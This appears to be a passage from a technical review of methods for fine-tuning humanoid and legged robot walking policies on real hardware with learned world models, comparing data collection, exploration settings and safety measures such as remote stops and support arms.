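A purely neural model can still work. Dai and colleagues trained one on more varied data and used it to adapt a real two-legged robot to a load of 80% of its own weight and to an oiled floor. They warn that a model trained on data from a single policy makes plausible but wrong predictions about everything else. They therefore collected data on the robot with the final policy from simulation, several earlier versions of it, and versions with moderate noise in their actions. They then used PPO to improve the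 policy entirely inside the model, without collecting more data from the robot. PPO limits how far each update can change a policy, so a short period of fine-tuning stays close to the original behaviour, and the data only had to cover behaviour close to the original. Dai and colleagues chose data-collection policies that kept the robot controllable.

*HumanoidNDM* (2026) criticises both independent noise, which makes a humanoid shake violently, and noise-free data, which covers too little. Its method applies to a humanoid that copies a reference motion, such as a squat or a walk. It breaks the planned joint movements into slow and fast waves, adds random amounts to the slow ones and recombines them. The policy then tries to follow the altered motion. A knee might rise slightly higher throughout a step, for example, but the motors receive no added jitter. The algorithm also adjusts the size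 of the changes according to how well the recorded data covers states and actions near the current policy's path.

In simulated tests of *HumanoidNDM* with changed weights, motors and friction, fine-tuning on 200 recorded attempts reduced the average position error of the body's parts by 30% and the rotation error by 47%. Another method with a learned model reduced these errors by 9% and 35%. The two methods differ in their data collection, model and policy training, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of varying the reference motion.

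### Exploring where the model is wrong

Random actions in a world model cannot damage anything directly, but they can lead the policy into states where the model's predictions are wrong. Ibarz and colleagues report that a planner can exploit such errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a deep lunge will carry the robot forward and leave it upright, the policy learns to lunge, and the real robot falls when it does. Removing the noise from the robot's commands does not prevent such a fall, because the lunge is now the policy's most likely action.

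The temperature therefore still matters for safety. In the tests at 1.5 m/s, Huang and colleagues found that a high temperature drove exploration into regions where the model was uncertain, which made learning unstable and lowered the final speed. The temperature from the simulation stage worked reasonably well, and lower values were more stable. For the T1, they start the temperature at about 0.035 in the first stage and 0.0008 in fine-tuning.

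A preliminary study showed a similar trade-off with PPO. A wide spread of actions took the simulated robot into states the model had learned poorly, while a narrow spread explored too little, and some runs learned nothing. Huang and colleagues then gave PPO a policy like SAC's, which can choose a different spread in each state. All eight runs became stable, although PPO still needed two to three times as much data as SAC. This is good evidence for adapting the randomness to the state but weaker evidence for the entropy bonus, because the test changed the policy's form and not the objective.

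### On the real Booster T1

For the hardware test, Huang and colleagues chose a policy that had failed on the real robot. They had trained it on flat ground and removed all the penalties on energy use except the one for abrupt changes of action. The robot was unstable at first. After 80 to 590 seconds of data, it walked more upright, with a smoother gait and a steadier forward speed. Returns improved in all three training runs.

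The experiment shows that LIFT can repair a weak policy with a few minutes of data, but not how much it would improve the best policy from simulation, which could already walk outdoors. Huang and colleagues did not run the same test with random actions on the robot, so how many falls the noise-free approach prevented is unknown.

Operators still had to stop the robot remotely if it behaved dangerously, for example by drifting towards an obstacle. An attempt also ended automatically when the robot went beyond limits like those in the simulation. The robot then switched to a mode in which its motors resisted movement, and its standard walking controller brought it back to the starting area. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that noise-free walking is still risky because the policy itself can be wrong, and suggest adding a recovery policy or a robot that helps with resets.

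The T1 also needed outside equipment because it cannot measure the height of its own body. A motion-capture system measured the height with cameras around the room, which limited the space for walking. The researchers estimated speed by adding up accelerometer readings, a method in which small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² would make the estimate wrong by 0.4 m/s after eight seconds, and the target speed was only 0.6 m/s.

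Later methods avoid the cameras. Dai and colleagues criticise LIFT for needing quantities a robot cannot easily measure, and they fine-tune a model that uses only the robot's own sensors. *HumanoidNDM* estimates body height from the joint angles and the direction of gravity. It assumes that the robot always touches the ground, which would be false during a jump.

Each attempt on the T1 lasted at most eight seconds, so 590 seconds of data required at least 74 attempts. The robot had to wait after each attempt while the computer updated the model and the policy. Training took several hours and required frequent battery changes. Huang and colleagues expect to shorten the process by collecting data and training at the same time.

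### Adapting robots that still act randomly

Other recent work keeps some randomness on the robot and protects it in other ways.

| Work | Robot | Variation on the robot | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Booster T1 humanoid | None added | Operators and automatic stops |
| Dai and colleagues | Two-legged robot | Several policies, some with moderate noise | Policies close to one that already walks |
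| *HumanoidNDM* | Unitree G1 humanoid | Slow changes to the reference motion | The policy's own balance |
| As and colleagues | Franka arm, Go1, race car | SAC's random actions | Training in simulation, human resets |
| *Robot Trains Robot* | ToddlerBot, a small humanoid | PPO's random actions | A robot arm holding it up |

The changes that As and colleagues made to SAC brought the Franka arm close to a perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets. The race car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts. They did more than 100 training runs on real robots, far more than most hardware studies. But none of these robots tips over as easily as a humanoid, and people had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

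*SLowRL* (2026) fine-tunes a four-legged robot's policy with a safety filter that can switch to a recovery policy. It also restricts learning to a small set of adjustments, on the theory that moving from simulation to reality requires only a small correction. This shortens practice on the robot, so it has less time in which to fall.

*Robot Trains Robot* restricts learning even further. Its policy takes an extra list of numbers describing the physics, and on the real robot PPO adjusts only those numbers. Adjusting the whole policy worked at first, but training soon collapsed. ToddlerBot, which weighs 3.4 kg, hung from the arm by elastic ropes and doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes of training.

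When the arm was held high throughout training, ToddlerBot improved quickly but came to rely on the ropes, and its performance collapsed when the arm was lowered for the test. When the arm was low from the start, the robot fell often and produced poor data. The best results came from lowering the arm gradually, by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until the ropes carried almost none of the robot's weight.
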